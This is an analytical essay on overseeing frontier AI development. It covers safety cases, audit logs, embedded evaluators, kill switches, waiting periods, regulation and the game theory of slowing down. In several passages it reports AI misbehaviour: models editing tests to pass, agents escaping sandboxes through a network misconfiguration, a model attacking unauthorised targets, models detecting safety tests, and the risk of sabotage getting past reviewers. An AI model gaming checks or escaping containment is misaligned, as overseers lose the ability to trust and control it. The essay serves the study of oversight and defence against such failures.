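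The choice of cases matters even more. Using fossil fuels as an example instead of CFCs would make late control look much worse, since governments have known about global warming for decades and still struggle to limit it. Including blinding laser weapons would make early control look better, because governments agreed to ban them in 1995, before any army had used them widely. Writers also tend to remember dramatic successes and failures, so famous cases are unlikely to be typical.

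Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, and reports similar warnings in them. Nobody can test what would have happened if Baruch had offered better terms, and the bomb is a single case. AI also differs from the bomb in that it is mostly software, it changes faster, and private companies lead its development. People also disagree more about AI's dangers than they did about the bomb's after Hiroshima.

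Hatz still defends the comparison, partly because a failure can be a useful warning even when two technologies are very different. In one of the works in the review, the philosopher Toby Ord points out that Soviet spies obtained secrets from the American bomb project despite its heavy security. He concludes that AI developers should not leave safety work until just before they build a very powerful system, because rivals would be close behind and leave them little time for it. His argument supports starting safety research early, whether or not early laws are a good idea.

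Nuclear history can also widen the range of policies that people take seriously. After 1945, governments seriously considered giving an international body control over their most powerful weapon, an idea that would normally have sounded absurd. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) uses historical precedents in this way to support a draft treaty on AI. It adds that a precedent shows only that governments can carry out a measure. Whether the measure would work for AI needs a separate argument.

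### A technology that helps to build itself

In Summerscales' article, the Los Alamos historian Nic Lewis asks, "Are we in September 1945, for AI?" One reason to doubt the comparison is that none of the four technologies took part in its own development as AI does. Biologists used enzymes from engineered bacteria to engineer more bacteria, which is recursion in Dean Ball's weak sense, but the bacteria did not suggest experiments or write up the results, as AI does.

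This makes the late successes less reassuring. Nuclear weapons became far more powerful and numerous in the 22 years between the Baruch Plan and the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but people still designed every one of them. CFC molecules were the same in 1987 as in 1930, so what chemists had learned about them still applied. If AI systems do most of the work on their successors, a government that waits may face systems that people understand less well each year, and may have to rely on AI to explain them.

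AI could also make late control easier by helping people design safeguards, which warheads and refrigerators could not do. Claude agents have already found ways to correct known faults in other models. No earlier technology did this, so we can't tell from history whether AI would help correct faults faster than new ones appear.

For now, people make most of the important decisions in AI development, so the older cases remain a reasonable guide to some problems. A company that holds the only copies of a model is in much the same position as the American government with its warheads in 1962. Wiesner could list which weapons would accept a lock because engineers understood how each one worked. But developers can't yet make a similar list for a frontier model's behaviour, even when they hold every copy.

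## What building oversight in would involve

A company that can't predict how its model will behave has to check for problems at every stage of development and decide beforehand who can stop the work. Suppose a company is starting on a new frontier model, which will later help develop the next one. Since the July break-in, OpenAI and Anthropic have changed, or said how they intend to change, most of the steps such a model goes through. Their plans are detailed enough to follow one model from beginning to end, although most of the evidence that the plans work comes from the same two companies.

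### Choosing the design and the data

Security for a model's weights is best put in place before the weights exist. Anthropic has put off pretraining its next model from November 2026 to January 2027 at the earliest, partly to improve security. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that the company has moved dozens of technical staff to safety and similar work and is moving more than 100 others. Its most sensitive models must now run on computers that few employees can use. Anthropic also found and fixed over 18,000 security issues in its own systems, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, though the number doesn't show how many were serious.

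Anthropic is also revising its training data and tasks. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, a program scores the results, and training strengthens whatever scored well. Suppose a task is to repair code until it passes a test, and the model edits the test instead. If the scoring program doesn't detect the edit, training teaches the model to cheat. OpenAI therefore recommends that people and AI agents search the training tasks for such flaws, and that scoring programs penalise attempts to exploit them. OpenAI would also keep automated scorers from seeing a model's reasoning, so that training doesn't teach the model to hide its reasoning, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*.

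Researchers and their managers make these choices, usually long before any outsider hears about them. The first sign of a bad choice would appear in partly trained versions of the model. The company could give each version impossible tasks and count how often it claims to have succeeded. The company could also regularly measure how well a monitor can follow the model's reasoning.

### A safety case before a large training run

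Before each of the most important training runs, someone should have to write down why it will be safe. Engineers in industries such as aviation and nuclear power call this document a safety case. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) describe it as a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use in a particular setting. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) applies the idea to a system's development too, including its design and training.

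A safety case has to connect each claim to evidence. If the claim is that a model can't reach the internet during training, the evidence might include a map of the network and a report from a team that tried to break out. The writers should also list what would prove the claim wrong, such as a single mistake in the network's settings that lets the model out. The OpenAI agent that reached a public chatbot on 20 September got out through a mistake of this kind, in the settings of the system that looks up internet addresses.

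OpenAI published its guidelines eight days later. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" because each new level of capability brings behaviour that is hard to foresee.

*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, by 卜, describes several checks in the procedure. A colleague who did not write the case looks for holes in it and separately estimates the risk, and the training team has to reply. The case then goes to senior leaders, including the head of research or a vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist, any one of whom can veto the run. If staff later discover a flaw that undermines the case, they must be ready to pause every run that depends on it.

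OpenAI had already tried one way of gathering evidence in August, when it kept its largest planned run on hold while it trained smaller models to see how they behaved and whether its safeguards worked. Finding a fault in a small run is less expensive, but a larger model may behave in ways that developers could not have predicted from the smaller one.

thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thinks the guidelines would be a great improvement if OpenAI carried them out in full, though still not an adequate safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI. He would also give vetoes to the board and to technical staff, so that one level of management doesn't hold all of them. This seems right, because executives who want to launch a model on time may all make the same mistake.

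A safety case has plainly failed if an incident contradicts one of its claims, but a review that has become a formality is harder to spot. If leaders approved 50 cases in a row without changing any, the teams might have been very careful, or the leaders might have stopped reading. An outsider could find out which by comparing the written objections with the replies.

### Records of what AI changed

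Once training begins, AI systems write much of the code, produce some of the data and score many of the answers. OpenAI wants to keep transcripts of its agents' actions in write-once storage, where nobody can alter them. Otherwise an agent with enough access could rewrite them, or an engineer could change them by accident.

According to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, staff should also be able to trace every later use of a model that turns out to be misaligned. Suppose an old model wrote three million training examples for a new one and scored answers for another. If the company discovers that the old model favours flattery, it has to find and remove those examples and score the answers again.

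These measures record what the AI did, but the company also needs to know what people decided. For each change to the training process, the company could store which model proposed it, who approved it, how long that person examined it and which tests it had passed. Programmers' software already normally records who wrote each change, and often who approved it. Recording review time as well would reveal if a manager had approved 400 changes in one afternoon.

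The company would have to decide who can read the record. OpenAI would let employees request the raw transcripts of a serious incident during the investigation, and would publish the findings afterwards. An investigation that only the responsible team could follow would be much easier to suppress.

### Evaluators inside the company

A company could still document its safety case thoroughly while judging itself too leniently. Amodei therefore wants embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside an AI company with much the same access as its staff. He says Anthropic has begun working with them and that September's White House accord recommends similar steps for the whole industry.

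An embedded evaluator could watch a company write its report, while an auditor usually receives the finished document. The evaluator could hear a researcher say that a result looks odd before anyone leaves it out. That matters because a company can make a report look better than its practice. thezvi doubts that lawmakers could specify a risk report that a determined company would find hard to game. He says Anthropic wrote one safety framework for California's law and keeps another for its real decisions. An embedded evaluator could see which framework the staff follow.

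But thezvi also says that companies have not provided the full access they promised. Even a company with nothing to hide about safety has trade secrets, and protecting them from outside evaluators is expensive and annoying. A sensible compromise would be to let evaluators read everything, publish what doesn't expose a trade secret, and give the full version to an official with the power to act on it.

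The clearest sign of failure would be an evaluator learning about an incident from the newspapers. Refused requests for access would give an earlier warning, so evaluators should be free to publish how often the company refused them, even when they can't describe what they asked for.

### Tests before employees use the model

A frontier model can do harm before any customer sees it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a safety review before a model moves from research to use by employees, and another before its release to the public. During research, the model works in sandboxes, sealed environments without live internet access. Teams of OpenAI's strongest models try to escape or to contact agents they should be isolated from.

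The risks grow when employees start using the model, because they can connect it to the internet and to the company's code and internal messages. The review before this stage therefore matters as much as the one before release. At OpenAI, an internal advisory group may examine the decision, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee it.

Tests will still miss some failures. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that when a limited group of employees used a model that could work on a problem for a long time, it failed in ways the earlier tests had not covered. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures, and started to monitor whole sequences of actions before restoring limited access. This was a good use of a small trial, but it also shows that passing the tests did not mean the model was ready.

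A company could count the serious faults it discovers only once a model is in use. If the number rises from one model to the next, its tests are falling behind. thezvi would go further and count every attempt at misbehaviour as an incident, including those a safeguard stopped. Counting only successful attempts would make a model look safe if its attempts happened to fail.

### Stopping the model and going back

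The company also needs a way to stop a model that gets past these safeguards. OpenAI has built a central control that can halt further output from its research models within 35 seconds of an order, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. The control is part of the infrastructure that runs the models, so it doesn't depend on each project having its own off switch.

Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that in September a person began to examine the alarm three minutes after it went off, yet the run continued for about two and a half hours. A 35-second switch would shorten any part of that delay that came from carrying out the order to stop, but not the time taken to decide to give it.

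OpenAI's new guidelines would pause a run automatically if nobody acknowledged an urgent alarm in time. This would probably not have helped in September either, because somebody responded within minutes. The company's existing 30-minute rule for severe alarms is stronger, because acknowledging the alarm does not satisfy it. OpenAI could make that rule automatic too, though this would cause some needless interruptions. The monitoring already adds about 20 per cent to the computing power that the monitored models use, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026).

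A company that stops a faulty model may want to return to an earlier version. To do so, it needs saved copies and records of which later models the faulty one helped to train. Restoring an earlier version won't undo a break-in or recover a stolen file.

### A wait before the model helps to build its successor

Anthropic now waits 14 days after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier before using that model for research meant to make future models more capable. Safety and security work is exempt once the company has confirmed that the model is safe to use internally. In his essay of 30 November 2026, Amodei asks for a law that would extend the wait to between 60 and 90 days and let a qualified agency lengthen it further. This would give people more time to study a new model before it influences the next one.

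An invented example shows how much difference the length makes. Suppose a company finishes a new model every 120 days, and each model raises the pace of research from 1.0 to 1.3 once researchers can use it. During the wait of *w* days they work at the old pace, so the average over the whole cycle is:

(*w* × 1.0 + (120 − *w*) × 1.3) / 120

| Wait | Average pace of research | Share of the speed-up that remains |
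|---|---|---|
| None | 1.30 | 100% |
| 14 days | 1.27 | 88% |
| 60 days | 1.15 | 50% |
| 90 days | 1.08 | 25% |

Anthropic's wait therefore changes little at this speed, while the proposed law would remove between half and three-quarters of the gain. But any fixed wait has more effect as development gets faster. If the company finished a model every 30 days, the same 14-day wait would reduce the average to 1.16.

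The wait also limits how often the loop can repeat. If each model has to wait 60 days before it helps with the next, improvements can pass from model to model only about six times a year, however clever the models become. A 90-day wait lowers the limit to about four times a year, and a 14-day wait raises it to about 26. This limit is the best argument for comparing the wait to a reactor's control rod, because it slows the loop without stopping it. Each model can still be better than the last and can still pass on its faults.

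How people use the time matters as much as its length. METR's study of Anthropic's research speed took eleven weeks, which would fit into 90 days but not 60 or 14. Testing a single model may take less time. An evaluator already inside the company could start at once.

The rule would also be easy to evade if lawmakers wrote it carelessly. A company could put off the last day of training while using the nearly finished model for research. It could also release a series of small improvements, none of which counted as a large advance.

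The exemption for safety work creates another difficulty. It is sensible, because otherwise a company couldn't use its best tools to check its newest model. But teaching a model to follow instructions more reliably makes it both safer and more useful, so somebody has to judge which purpose the work serves. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* raises a similar problem with its own preferred policy, under which auditors would need to recognise when a company was using AI to automate AI research.

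That policy would limit the risk a company may create instead of the speed at which it works. The AI Futures Project gives the example of a 1 per cent monthly cap on existential risk, which outside assessors would enforce. If a company used its whole allowance every month, the total risk would reach about 11 per cent over a year. The project admits that the policy would need more preparation and be hard to carry out well. A waiting period is cruder, but an official can check it using dates and a record of how the company used the model.

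### A limit on how far AI may exceed people

OpenAI published a different proposal on the same day. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, want to limit how far AI systems' intelligence may exceed human abilities. Developers would have to put safeguards in place before crossing each new threshold, according to Business Standard. Altman and Brockman argue that people might lose control even of a system that shares their aims, because they could no longer understand or challenge its decisions.

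OpenAI's proposal would require a company to stop at the threshold until it could show that its safeguards were good enough. A company that only had to wait 90 days after every model could still end up with systems that nobody understood.

There is no agreed way to measure the gap between AI and human ability. A model may be far better than any mathematician at one kind of proof and worse than a trainee at planning a research project. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted summary of the essay, mentions perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, as one of several tests. Perplexity is convenient for comparing some models with each other, but it is a poor measure of the gap between models and people, because language models were better than people at predicting the next word years before they could do much research.

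OpenAI would begin with monitorability, which is how easily people or monitors can detect a model's mistakes and misbehaviour. This is a good choice because it concerns oversight directly. But the company hasn't specified the threshold or how a developer would pass the check. OpenAI released Astra, which by the company's own account was harder to monitor than its predecessor. A useful threshold would have to make clear whether a developer could release a less monitorable model again.

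### What the law requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act already requires companies to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, ignore or reverse that output, and stop the system with a button or something similar. They should also know about automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too readily. When a system identifies somebody from a distance, for example by their face, two qualified people generally have to confirm the match before anyone acts on it.

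If a company sells a program that ranks job applicants, the recruiter using it needs enough information to see when the program may be wrong, and a way to overrule it. Article 14 lets the developer either build these measures into the program or specify measures for the customer to introduce.

But Article 14 covers the use of certain systems rather than the development of frontier models. The high-risk list includes recruitment, education, credit, border control and policing, as well as AI that performs a safety function in some products. The Act exempts military uses and most research and testing before a system reaches the market. Article 14 therefore doesn't cover an AI agent that rewrites its successor's training code inside a laboratory, although such an agent matters far more to this debate than a program that ranks job applicants. The Digital Omnibus has also postponed the duties for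 the systems that the article does cover.

The Act also requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to test them against attack, report serious incidents and keep them secure. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company applies European and Californian rules. It covers the models OpenAI has released, but it covers internal use only in some cases, where a model might get around oversight.

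Amodei's outline for American legislation would start much earlier. The table compares it with what companies do now.

| Decision | Who makes it now | What Amodei's proposed law would add |
|---|---|---|
| Start training a new frontier model | The company | A compulsory risk assessment, and official power to block the training |
| Let employees use it | The company | Another risk assessment, and power to block its use |
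| Use it to improve the next model | The company, after 14 days at Anthropic | A wait of 60 to 90 days, which an agency could extend |
| Release it to the public | The company, subject to existing law | Testing by the government or an approved outsider, and power to block the release |

Evaluators would work inside the company throughout. The law would also let officials halt training or use if a model reached a set level of ability without matching safeguards. Engineers would still choose the architecture, so they could pick a design that is hard to oversee and discover the problem at the next assessment.

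### Inside the model or outside it

People who accept all these steps may still disagree about where to put oversight. A developer can try to build it into the model, by training the model to report honestly and stop when told to, or keep it separate, in monitors, locks and records that the model can't change. Separate oversight can still be built in before a system is finished. For example, a permanent record of an agent's actions is separate from the agent, but staff have to set it up before the agent begins work.

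Oversight built into a model goes wherever the model goes. It works before the model acts and doesn't need a second system to inspect every step. But the same training gives a model both its abilities and its honesty, so one mistake can damage both. A model that has learned to deceive people may also lie when asked whether it is telling the truth.

A separate monitor can keep working when the model's training has gone wrong, and outsiders can examine it without trusting the model. But it has less information, and a capable model may find a way around it. OpenAI combines the two approaches in software that reads a model's internal activity at every token and passes anything suspicious to other AI systems, which review what the model did.

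During training, OpenAI relies mainly on sandboxes and monitoring, because it can't yet be sure that the model is aligned. Once employees and customers have the model, the company relies more on alignment and on controls in the surrounding system. This shift is hard to avoid, since a model that can't reach anything is of little use, but it means that the company depends more on the model's good behaviour when the model has more opportunities to misbehave.

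Separate oversight has been tested more directly. OpenAI replayed a recording of the July break-in with its new safeguards switched on, and the safeguards alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped. But OpenAI designed the safeguards knowing what had happened, and agents in a recording can't change their behaviour when somebody starts watching. The September escape was a better test because it was real, and the monitors detected it quickly.

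Evidence conflicts on how well oversight built into a model works. GPT-6 Astra never exceeded its limits in OpenAI's own test of difficult tasks, but it often attacked unauthorised targets in the UK government's simulations. For now, relying on a model's training alone would be unwise, but so would giving up on it, because people who steal a model may first remove its separate safeguards.

### When the rules themselves are wrong

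A law about how companies build AI could keep them using a poor design long after engineers had found a better one. Caputo (2025) warned in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that governments were basing their rules on the scale of pretraining just as companies were turning to other methods, such as letting a model reason for longer before it answers. A rule that applies only above a certain amount of training might miss a dangerous model built with these methods.

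Pretraining still matters, as Anthropic's decision to delay it shows. But Caputo's warning applies to newer proposals too. OpenAI wrote its guidelines for reinforcement learning, so a law that copied them would cover the wrong stage if developers moved to systems that keep learning while people use them. Amodei's waiting period would probably stay useful longer, because it depends on what a company uses a model for, not on how the model was trained.

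Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, accepts that early safety practices will be rough, like the first simple version of a product, but thinks companies should adopt them anyway and improve them as they learn. He thinks critics should spend less time complaining that the practices lack rigour and more time checking how often companies revise them and whether they ever answer their open questions.

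This works better for company policies than for laws, because a company can rewrite its policy within days, though it can weaken the policy just as quickly. A law could require companies to produce a safety case and let an agency update what the case must contain. A company would then have to explain any change that loosened its own rules.

### Who checks the regulator

A regulator that can stop AI development could also abuse that power. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company, raised this objection within hours of Amodei's essay. He complained that Amodei wrote at length about aligning AI but never about aligning the officials who would have the power to stop it. He also expects the leading companies, which can afford the most lawyers, to write the rules and keep others out. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) takes its title from his verdict on the plan.

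In June Amodei wanted to limit the power to four dangers and guard against political favouritism, and he now asks for clear procedures. But an official who wants to punish a company could still claim that its model was dangerous, and the public might not be able to see the evidence.

Officials may also try to stop AI development without any special power to do so. In September, Florida's attorney general asked a court for an emergency order to halt the development of ChatGPT until independent outsiders had approved its safeguards. thezvi thought the attorney general was confusing several issues. A court at least has to hear the company's side and give reasons, and a new agency should have to do the same.

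Lawmakers could make abuse harder by having every order to stop expire after, say, 30 days unless the agency renewed it and gave its reasons to a judge. They could also let the agency halt a model but not use it, copy it or tell the company what to build. A wrongful order would still delay a company by weeks and might help a rival, but that harm is smaller and easier to repair than the harm from giving officials control of the model.

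### Approval in name only

Human approval could also become a formality, which would be worse than no approval if it persuaded everyone that a person was in charge. If AI systems proposed 480 changes to a training process every day and one engineer had eight hours to review them, the engineer would have one minute for each change, which is enough time to approve it but not to review it properly.

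The company could instead choose 16 of the changes at random and have the engineer spend half an hour checking each one. Suppose 5 per cent of all changes contain a serious fault, and half an hour is always enough to find it. The engineer has about a 56 per cent chance of finding at least one fault on the first day, and a 98 per cent chance within five days. Once a fault was found, the company could halt the rest of the changes until it knew the cause.

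Random checks are much less useful against a single act of sabotage. If only one of the 480 changes is dangerous, the engineer has about a 3 per cent chance of checking it. The company would therefore have to review every change to the monitors, the scoring programs and the agents' access rights, and slow the AI down whenever those changes arrived faster than people could read them.

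## Whether early measures survive competition and politics

A company that slows its AI down so that people can read every important change may lose customers to rivals that don't wait. If it loses too many, it may drop a safeguard before anyone finds out whether it works.

### A choice for two companies

Suppose companies A and B each decide whether to slow down for safety or to race. The table gives A's payoff first, then B's. The numbers are invented, and higher is better.

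| | B slows down | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows down** | 6, 6 | 0, 8 |
| **A races** | 8, 0 | 2, 2 |

Both companies prefer slowing down together, which gives them 6 each, to racing together, which gives them 2 each. But if B slows down, A can get 8 by racing, and if B races, A gets 2 by racing and 0 by slowing down. A therefore does better by racing whatever B does. B faces the same choice, so both race and end up with 2. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* applies the term to Anthropic and OpenAI.

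A rule that binds both companies can change the payoffs. Suppose inspectors have a probability *p* of catching a company that races, and impose a penalty of *F* when they do. Racing is then worth *pF* less on average. Once *pF* is greater than 2, each company does better by slowing down, whatever the other does. A penalty of 5 is therefore enough only if inspectors catch more than 40 per cent of violations, and a penalty of 1 is too small even if they catch all of them.

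Existing fines are tiny by this standard. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, allows at most $1 million per violation. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, or $1 million about every eight minutes. Fines of that size could hardly enforce a law that ordered companies to slow down, which SB 53 does not do.

The companies may face an easier problem than the prisoner's dilemma. Anthropic said in June that it expected to slow down if other leading developers verifiably did the same. A company that means this would rather slow down with its rivals than win the race, perhaps because it is afraid of what the winner would build. In the table, A's payoff for racing while B slows down would fall from 8 to 5. If *p* is the chance that B slows down, A gets 6*p* on average by slowing down and 5*p* + 2(1 − *p*) by racing. A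 should therefore slow down if it is more than two-thirds sure that B will too. Inspectors could provide that assurance without fining anyone.

More rivals make this harder. If A has four rivals, each with an independent 90 per cent chance of slowing down, the chance that they all do is 66 per cent, which is just too low. One sceptic told Scientific American in June that "Elon Musk would never slow down". By September Musk was publicly calling for a slowdown, but he can do that without slowing down, so his rivals shouldn't take much comfort from it.

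Automation also makes it more dangerous to slow down alone. Rodriguez explains that if OpenAI pauses for a month today, its competitors gain about a month. If a competitor had fully automated its research, it might do several months' work in that month. Suppose the payoff for slowing down alone falls from 0 to −6. A would then have to be 89 per cent sure that B would slow down too, instead of 67 per cent. This added risk is a good reason to agree on common rules early, even if nobody knows when AI will become dangerous.

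Competition can also reward caution, which Amodei calls a "Race to the Top". When a recruit chooses Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice after a few recruits do this. But thezvi worries that some applicants praise Anthropic's practices because they want the job, which would give its rivals a false idea of what attracts good staff. Practices that help with recruitment are also likely to be easier for a company to adopt than a long delay.

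### What the companies promised

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy used to require the company to stop developing more powerful models if its safeguards had not kept up. On 24 February 2026 Anthropic removed this requirement. The company argued that if only careful developers paused, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" (quoted in Shapero, 2026, *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*). It also blamed stronger competition and the lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost.

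In the new policy, Anthropic makes two weaker promises. It will match or exceed its competitors' safety efforts, and it will delay development if its leaders believe both that it is ahead in the AI race and that the risk of catastrophe is significant, according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Rolls Back AI Safety Pledge*. Anthropic may seldom be ahead for long. Yeni Safak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* reports that none of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google has kept the market lead for long.

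OpenAI's promises also depend on its rivals. The company's 2025 safety framework lets it relax its requirements if a competitor goes without similar safeguards. Rodriguez describes this as permission to cut corners when somebody else does, which is a little harsh. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have really changed, announce the adjustment, and conclude that it doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, though the company itself judges whether it has met these conditions.

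Together, these policies could lower standards across the industry. If a third company releases a dangerous model without safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own. Anthropic could then relax too and still match its competitors. Responding to competitors can also raise standards, as it did when OpenAI followed Anthropic's commitment to embedded evaluators, but neither policy prevents a general decline.

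### What the companies did

The companies have sometimes been more cautious than their rules required. Anthropic held back Claude Mythos from February to June 2026. Amodei, quoted in Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, said the company probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" as a result.

Anthropic's most recent delay pushed back a training run, rather than a release, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as calling the six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that no security incident prompted the delay and that Anthropic will extend it if it isn't satisfied by January.

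Anthropic had told investors about the delay a month earlier. In its share prospectus of 26 October, the company warned that pauses in training could postpone revenue and leave it behind competitors, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures*. The disclosure makes it less likely that Anthropic invented the delay for publicity, because a company can face legal action over a false statement in a prospectus.

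Its competitors did not wait. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, and Google released Gemini 4 Neon the next day. *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) describes the model as offering frontier-level intelligence for coding and analysis at a lower cost. *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) counts it as Google's fourth model in seven weeks and ranks it third, behind GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2.

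Anthropic was still near the top after releasing Fable 5.2 on 9 November, but that is little evidence of what the delay will cost, because the delay affects a model that customers have not seen yet. More than 80 per cent of Anthropic's revenue in the latest quarter came from models less than six months old. If a new model sells well for six months before rivals overtake it, and they don't slow down, Anthropic could lose almost a quarter of that time to a six-week delay. Release delays are expensive because companies recover much of the cost of training in the first few months of sales, according to a passage that Willison (2026) posted in June.

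Investors do not seem to have minded. OpenAI kept its largest training run on hold in August, and Heath (2026), in *Will Anthropic slow down?*, thought a listed company doing the same would probably have seen a strong market reaction. AI shares fell in September, after the heads of the leading companies called for a slower pace. But on 30 November, the day of Amodei's essay, Anthropic's shares rose about 7 per cent in the morning and closed 15.9 per cent higher. Tech Trenches points out that index funds had to buy the stock that day, so nobody can tell how much of the rise was due to the essay.

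Outsiders also can't confirm how long the delay is. Tech Trenches, a critic of Anthropic, notes that nobody outside the company saw the original date or will see training begin. An embedded evaluator with access to the schedule could easily confirm the delay's length.

Companies have therefore shown voluntary restraint, but so far it has lasted weeks or a few months, and each company has decided when to end its own. Thezvi concludes from the prospectus that Anthropic will accept embedded evaluators on its own but won't limit the pace of frontier development unless the whole industry does. He also reads the company's core business plan as closing the development loop, because Anthropic claims in the prospectus that it will otherwise lose to its rivals. According to Business Standard, OpenAI also wants common standards, so that companies that take more time over safety aren't at a disadvantage.

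### Checking that everyone has slowed down

An agreement to slow down would need a trigger, and Rodriguez compares two kinds. Under a checkpoint, a company whose model reaches a dangerous level of ability must show that it can control the model before making it more powerful. A speed limit applies all the time, for instance as a cap on the computing power a company may use to train one model.

A checkpoint delays a company only until the company solves the problem. But it relies on safety tests, which models can often detect. The dangerous model also already exists by the time the checkpoint applies, so someone could steal it.

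A speed limit avoids these difficulties but has to account for better methods. Suppose the cap on computing power doubles every year while new methods make each unit three times as useful. Training would still become six times as effective every year. To hold the increase to a doubling, regulators would have to cut the cap by a third each year, and companies with new data centres would fight the cuts.

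Someone also has to decide when a pause ends. A company judging itself has a reason to end the pause early, and a rival has a reason to keep finding fault. An independent body is the obvious choice, but it would need staff who understand the evidence. Thezvi similarly asks who would decide whether the risk reports in Amodei's proposed law are good enough, which the proposal doesn't settle.

The hardest part is finding a company that trains in secret. A very large training run is difficult to hide at a single site because it uses so much electricity. If each chip and its cooling use 1.5 kilowatts, 100,000 chips use 150 megawatts, as much as a small city. Inspectors could look for signs of that in electricity records and satellite images. If the company divided the chips among 100 sites, each would use only 1.5 megawatts and could pass for an ordinary commercial building, though training one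 model across so many sites is harder.

In a data centre that a company has declared, training and serving customers can look alike from the outside. If the company secretly uses 5 per cent of its chips there for training, inspectors who examine the work of 50 chips at random have a 92 per cent chance of finding at least one used for training. But they can't examine chips they don't know about, so they also need sales records from the chipmakers.

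Inspectors would also have to examine that work without learning trade secrets. A company could save intermediate versions of a model during training and commit to the record before it knows which part the inspectors will check. The inspectors would then repeat that part on a computer both sides trust. If the result doesn't match the record, the company has not described its training honestly. Alternatively, a secure device in or beside each chip could keep a log that is hard to alter.

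| Method | What it could reveal | What it could miss | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales records and chip counts | Missing chips | Smuggled chips | Usable now if sellers cooperate |
| Electricity records and satellite images | A large secret data centre | Work spread over small sites | Usable now |
| Inspections and repeated training | False accounts of declared work | Work on undeclared chips | Needs rules on access and tests at full scale |
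| Secure logs in or beside chips | Forbidden use of a chip | Tampering by a skilled government | Needs more development |
| Whistleblowers | Secret plans and projects | A small, loyal team | Needs legal protection |

The less developed methods matter most between countries that distrust each other. In *We must pressure AI companies*, Brakel (2026) asked governments in September to invest more in hardware that could verify a future agreement between the United States and China. He is the policy director of the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns for limits on AI. Even good verification hardware would not detect a researcher who finds a better method using a few chips.

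Starting with one country may be easier. The AI Futures Project suggests that the United States could begin with rules for its own companies, because its officials can already inspect businesses there without negotiating with a foreign government. It thinks the government could require American companies to slow down today with very little preparation, but a reader of its blog objected that no law allows this. New legislation could answer that objection, which is about authority rather than technology.

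### State laws and the White House accord

The United States has no federal law that limits how fast companies develop frontier models, so the states have acted first. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, took effect on 1 January 2026. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Both are transparency laws, as is Illinois's SB 315. Business Standard points out that the California and New York laws don't limit how quickly models can improve themselves.

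The White House accord of 29 September is broader in some ways but legally weaker, because no court can enforce it. President Trump and the heads of six technology companies agreed on internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee for each company. The accord might reassure companies that already want to slow down together, if the auditors check the right things and publish what they find, but it does nothing to stop a company that would rather win.

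Congress could strengthen the state laws or override them. In *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, Lotz (2026) quotes Amodei as wanting any federal bill to be "a floor rather than a ceiling", so that states could go further in most areas. Six weeks earlier, Politico had revealed a draft bill that Anthropic was promoting in Congress. According to Tech Trenches, the draft would have overridden state rules on risk disclosure, outside evaluators and incident reports. Only the Commerce Department could have asked a judge to halt a model, and only if there was an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries.

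An Anthropic employee said within days of the leak that the company would change the passage on state laws, so Amodei's essay may reflect a real change of position. But lawmakers should judge the company by the next draft it sends them, because the exceptions lawyers write into a draft can cancel a general principle.

### A new Congress and the same president

Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast for the careers charity 80,000 Hours, says Democrats will have at least 250 of the 435 seats in the House of Representatives and 56 of the 100 in the Senate. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to get past a filibuster, so an AI bill backed by all 56 Democrats would still need four Republicans. Wiblin thinks it could probably get them, since Republican senators such as Josh Hawley and Marsha Blackburn have already pushed for action.

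Trump opposes binding rules and can veto a bill. Overriding him would take 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House. If every Democrat agreed, Congress would still need 11 Republican senators and 40 Republican representatives. Wiblin thinks a bill weak enough to win that many votes might not be worth much.

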